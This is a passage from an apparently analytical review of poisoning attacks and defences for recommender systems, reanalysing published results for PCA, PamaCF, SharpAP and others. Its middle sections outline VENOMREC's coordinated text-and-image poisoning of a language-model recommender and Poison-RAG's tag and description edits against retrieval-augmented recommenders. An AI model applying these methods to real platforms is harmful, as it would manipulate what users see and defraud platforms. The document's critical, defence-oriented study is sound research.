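The supervised detectors, which look the most reliable, had an easier test than PCA because more of the users they examined were fake. Based on each detector's precision, its recall and the share of genuine users it flagged, we calculate that about 39% of users were fake in the tests of the three supervised detectors, compared with about 5% in the test of PCA. At an attack size of 1%, BayesDetector's error rates would give a precision of only 14%, so about six out of seven flagged users would be genuine.

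DegreeSAD's precision and recall also vary by no more than half a percentage point across five very different attacks. Wang and colleagues see this kind of consistency as a strength of the supervised methods, but it could also mean that most of the labelled fake users were the same in every test.

They then retrained the recommender on MovieLens 1M after using PCA to remove suspected fake users. Leg-UP went from the most successful attack at getting its targets into the top ten to the least successful, and the bandwagon attack lost much of its effect. But under the average attack and one based on a generative network, the targets rose after filtering. The team suggests that these fake users looked genuine or followed a pattern that PCA was not designed to detect. Either would explain why filtering didn't help, but not why the targets rose.

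A simpler explanation is that both attacks had backfired. They had lowered the targets' hit ratio from its normal 0.50% to 0.16% and 0.23%, so a filter that undid part of the attack would raise it again. Detection scores alone would not show this, and the team recommends that researchers always also report the targets' exposure.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the newer defences LoRec and PamaCF, also found that filters could do harm. Two methods for cleaning noisy histories sometimes made attacks more successful in their LoRec tests, as the noise filter had in their PamaCF tests. They reported that PamaCF itself did very well, with a hit ratio for target items that was on average 49.92% lower than with the best rival defence.

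### Three defences against a stronger attack

PamaCF did less well when the inventors of an attack tested it. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that attackers rarely know which recommender they face. Fake profiles computed on a surrogate model raised the targets' top-ten hit ratio by 32% when the real recommender was the same type as the surrogate, but by only 16% to 22% when it was a different type.

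Their method, SharpAP, designs fake profiles for whichever slightly altered version of the surrogate the attack would affect least. In the earlier notation, the attacker solves

$$\max_{F \in \mathcal{F}}\; \min_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon}\; A(\theta^*(F) + \Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is a small change to the trained surrogate's parameters. The attacker estimates the worst $\Delta$ with a single gradient step, much as adversarial personalised ranking does for the defender.

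Xie and colleagues justify SharpAP, a method that can be added to existing attacks, by assuming that the real recommender's vectors lie close to the surrogate's. This is doubtful, since rotating all user and item vectors together moves them a long way without changing any predicted score. The experiments are better evidence. Adding SharpAP to the RevAdv attack raised the share of LightGCN users with a target item in their top 20 from 4.9% to 6.4%. Without an attack, the share was 4.2%.

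The defence tests used MovieLens 1M and counted only 5-star ratings as positive feedback, which left 6,014 users and 3,232 films. The attackers had all this data but did not know the recommender. They added 60 fake users (an attack size of 1%), each with at most 38 films, to promote five target films. The defences were PCA, which removes suspected fake users; adversarial poisoning training (APT), which adds generated users that fit the data; and PamaCF, which perturbs each user's vector by a different amount during training.

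Some attacks aimed at everyone, and success was H@10, the share of users with at least one target film in their top ten. Others aimed only at women, and tried to leave men's recommendations alone. Their score was the difference between the two groups' hit ratios:

$$D@10 = H_{\text{women}}@10 - H_{\text{men}}@10$$

The table shows the results for RevAdv with SharpAP. A D@10 of 0.0362 means that the hit ratio was 3.62 percentage points higher among women than among men.

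| Audience and recommender | Measure | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, factorisation with BPR | H@10 | 0.0181 | 0.0162 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 |
| Everyone, LightGCN | H@10 | 0.0259 | 0.0241 | 0.0253 | 0.0216 |
| Women, factorisation with BPR | D@10 | 0.0362 | 0.0254 | 0.0279 | 0.0234 |
| Women, LightGCN | D@10 | 0.0626 | 0.0591 | 0.0574 | 0.0522 |

Every defence lowered every score, and PamaCF lowered each one the most. Some of the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. For example, APT lowered H@10 for LightGCN by only 0.06 percentage points, while H@20 varied by about 0.2 between runs in the undefended top-20 tests.

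Some of the gap measured by D@10 existed before the attack and should be subtracted. Women were already more likely than men to see the target films, by 0.0112 with BPR and 0.0351 with LightGCN. The attack added 0.0250 to the gap with BPR and 0.0275 with LightGCN. With BPR, PCA removed 43% of the added gap, APT 33% and PamaCF 51%. With LightGCN, they removed only 13%, 19% and 38%, respectively. These percentages assume that the defences would not have changed the original gap.

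A partial reduction means that some users no longer see the promoted film while others still do. The data included 1,705 women. If men's recommendations stayed the same, the attack on LightGCN showed a target film to about 47 more women, and PamaCF prevented this for 18 of them. D@10 can't be used to confirm these numbers, because it would also fall if the attack spread to men.

An attacker can also make up for a partial defence by opening more accounts or using a better method. Success rose as Xie and colleagues increased the attack size from 1% to 9%. They also added SharpAP to two other attacks, which gave 12 comparisons across both recommenders and both audiences. In 11 of them, the attack with SharpAP did better against PamaCF than the original attack did with no defence.

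PamaCF's lead over the other defences was also smaller than the 49.92% its inventors reported. In the four rows of the table, its score is 5% to 10% below that of the next-best defence. Part of the difference comes from the choice of targets. PamaCF's inventors promoted items that nobody would otherwise have seen, so the whole hit ratio was due to the attack. But even after we subtract the original gap between women and men, PamaCF's lead in the last two rows is only 14% and 23%.

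### Poison in item text and images

All of these defences look for false clicks or ratings, or limit their effect. Newer recommenders also use product descriptions and pictures, which gives attackers another way to manipulate them. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) attacked a recommender called VIP5, which uses a language model to combine an item's text and image with the user's history.

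If an attacker changes only the text, the unchanged image can keep the model's overall impression of the item roughly correct, and vice versa. VENOMREC therefore changes both in the same direction:

1. Take bestsellers in the target's category and average the vectors that a public model gives them.
2. Find the words and parts of the image that most affect how the model combines the two.
3. Alter these so that the target's vector moves towards the bestsellers' average, while keeping the text fluent and consistent with the image. Repeat from step 2.
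4. Add the altered item to the histories of the accounts the attacker controls.

On Amazon clothing data, an attacker with 0.1% of the accounts (about 39) could put a rarely bought product in the top 20 recommendations for 71.7% of users, up from zero. False histories alone reached 26.7% of users. Adding image changes raised this to 41.7%, adding separate text changes raised it to 56.2%, and coordinating the image and text changes raised it to 71.7%. The recommender's accuracy barely changed.

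Guan and colleagues then tested three filters. The first learns what normal user histories look like, from features such as their length and the popularity of their items, and removes histories that don't fit. The second standardises item text by removing punctuation, capitals and repeated words. The third deletes words that are rare or absent in clean reviews. The table gives the target's exposure, meaning the share of users whose lists included it. They ran the recommender with and without example interactions in its prompt.

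| Filter | Top 5, with examples | Top 20, with examples | Top 5, without | Top 20, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1158 | 0.7170 | 0.1337 | 0.7317 |
| User histories | 0.1135 | 0.7174 | 0.1297 | 0.7280 |
| Standardised text | 0.1482 | 0.7100 | 0.1361 | 0.6743 |
| Rare words | 0.0998 | 0.6820 | 0.0749 | 0.6357 |

The history filter made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because it never examines an item's text or image. Standardising the text lowered top-20 exposure slightly but raised top-5 exposure in both settings. Deleting rare words worked best and cut top-5 exposure by 44% when the prompt had no examples, but the product still appeared in the top 20 for 64% of users.

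These were fairly simple filters, and none examined the images. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* describes more specialised text defences. RewriteDetection uses a language model to judge whether another language model has altered an item's description, and P-Scanner trains a language model on many examples of poisoned titles. A text defence would still leave the attacker's image changes and false histories in place.

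The attack may also be harder to carry out in practice, because VENOMREC alters the numerical features that a network extracts from an image, while a real attacker would need to make a photo that produces those features. Coordinated editing also isn't always necessary. With a larger version of VIP5 on Amazon toy data, adding the target at random positions in users' histories gave it a top-20 exposure of 95.4%, compared with 96.5% for VENOMREC.

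Sellers don't need fake accounts to change the text of their own products. Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, studied this risk in recommenders that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Such a recommender first retrieves items whose text matches a user's tastes, and then has a language model rank them. The attacker changes only the tags, trying to promote unpopular films and demote popular ones. A tag $t$ for film $i$ gets the score

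$$\log\frac{P(t \mid \text{opposite class})}{P(t \mid \text{film's own class})} \times \cos(e_t, e_i)$$

To promote an unpopular film, the attacker looks for tags that are much more common on popular films and whose vectors $e_t$ are close to the film's vector $e_i$.

The attack demoted popular films but failed to promote unpopular ones, whose hit rate halved. To try to defend against this, Nazary and colleagues had a language model describe every film and generated new tags from the descriptions. They call this a partial defence because films of middling popularity held steady or did better.

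Their figures for popular films suggest the opposite. Changing one tag per film lowered the hit rate from 32.3% to 30.2% with the original data, and from 37.5% to 19.8% with the generated text. About 70% of the films had no tags originally, so generating tags for all of them may have made the recommender rely more on the information the attacker controlled.

In a follow-up, *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) told a language model to rewrite up to 10% of a film's description by adding emotional words, borrowing phrases from other films, or both. In one setting, this moved the promoted films up from an average position of 7.0 to 4.7. The researchers tested no defence but called for checks on where item text comes from.

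The study concludes that small edits can both promote and demote films, but promotion improved the films' positions in only nine of 18 comparisons, and demotion worked in only two of 18, by very little. Because these attacks often fail on their own, testing a defence against them could easily make it look more effective than it is.

### What the tests leave out

Two studies may use different versions of the same dataset. The RecAD version of MovieLens 1M has 567,533 interactions, while the SharpAP version has 226,310 because it discards every rating below 5 stars. Poison-RAG kept only 365 MovieLens users. Small datasets can also change how a defence behaves. Cooperative training, which combines three models, did slightly worse against random and average attacks on FilmTrust, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the dataset was too small to represent real data.

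The choice of target matters even more. Against LightGCN, RevAdv with SharpAP raised the top-20 hit ratio from 8.1% to 13.3% for popular films and from 0.5% to 0.9% for unpopular ones. A high hit ratio for popular targets can therefore be mostly what they had before the attack. For unpopular targets, a defence can cut the hit ratio by a large percentage while affecting very few users.

The studies also use different measures. SharpAP's H@10 counts a user once if any of five films appears in their recommendations, VENOMREC reports exposure to a single product, and Poison-RAG measures shifts between popular and unpopular films. LoRec also measures how much an attack changes people's recommendations overall, and reports that its defence kept the lists 99.67% consistent on average. This suggests little disruption to recommendations overall, but a target item can enter many lists without changing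 this figure much.

None of these comparisons included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to get around the defence being tested. SharpAP is designed to work against an unfamiliar recommender, but its surrogate model did not include PCA, APT or PamaCF. The results therefore show how well the defences work against attackers who do not account for them.

The experiments also add all the fake data at once and then train the recommender. On a working service, new users and items keep arriving, and the operator retrains the model repeatedly. This lets an attacker adjust to the results, but it also gives the operator several months to watch how accounts behave. A test with one round of training can't show whether a defence would gradually expose the attacker or the attacker would learn to avoid it.

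### From experiments to working platforms

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp, according to Wang and colleagues. We cannot tell from these demonstrations how often attackers succeed today, or how much of the services' protection comes from the recommender and how much from other checks.

Those other checks could matter a great deal. Mao and colleagues note that many sites limit how many accounts people can register from one device or internet address. If a platform's checks blocked nine out of ten fake accounts, an attacker who needed 500 would have to create 5,000, whatever recommender the platform used.

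Evidence from real fraud has a different weakness, because nobody has a complete list of the fake users. *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?* (Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera, 2018) examined how shilling in a real-life setting affected the recommender's performance and which kinds of users it affected most. Such studies depend on somebody's judgement of which reviews are fraudulent, just as GraphRfi depended on Yelp's filter, so they can't count the fraud that everyone missed. A platform could better estimate how much fraud it misses by planting its own fake accounts and counting how many its systems catch.

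Limits on accounts do little about a seller who rewrites a product description, since sellers are allowed to do that. Recommenders that use language models are already in service, including Amazon's Rufus, ByteDance's HLLM and Kuaishou's OneRec. Their platforms also have to judge whether an edit describes the product better or only raises its ranking.
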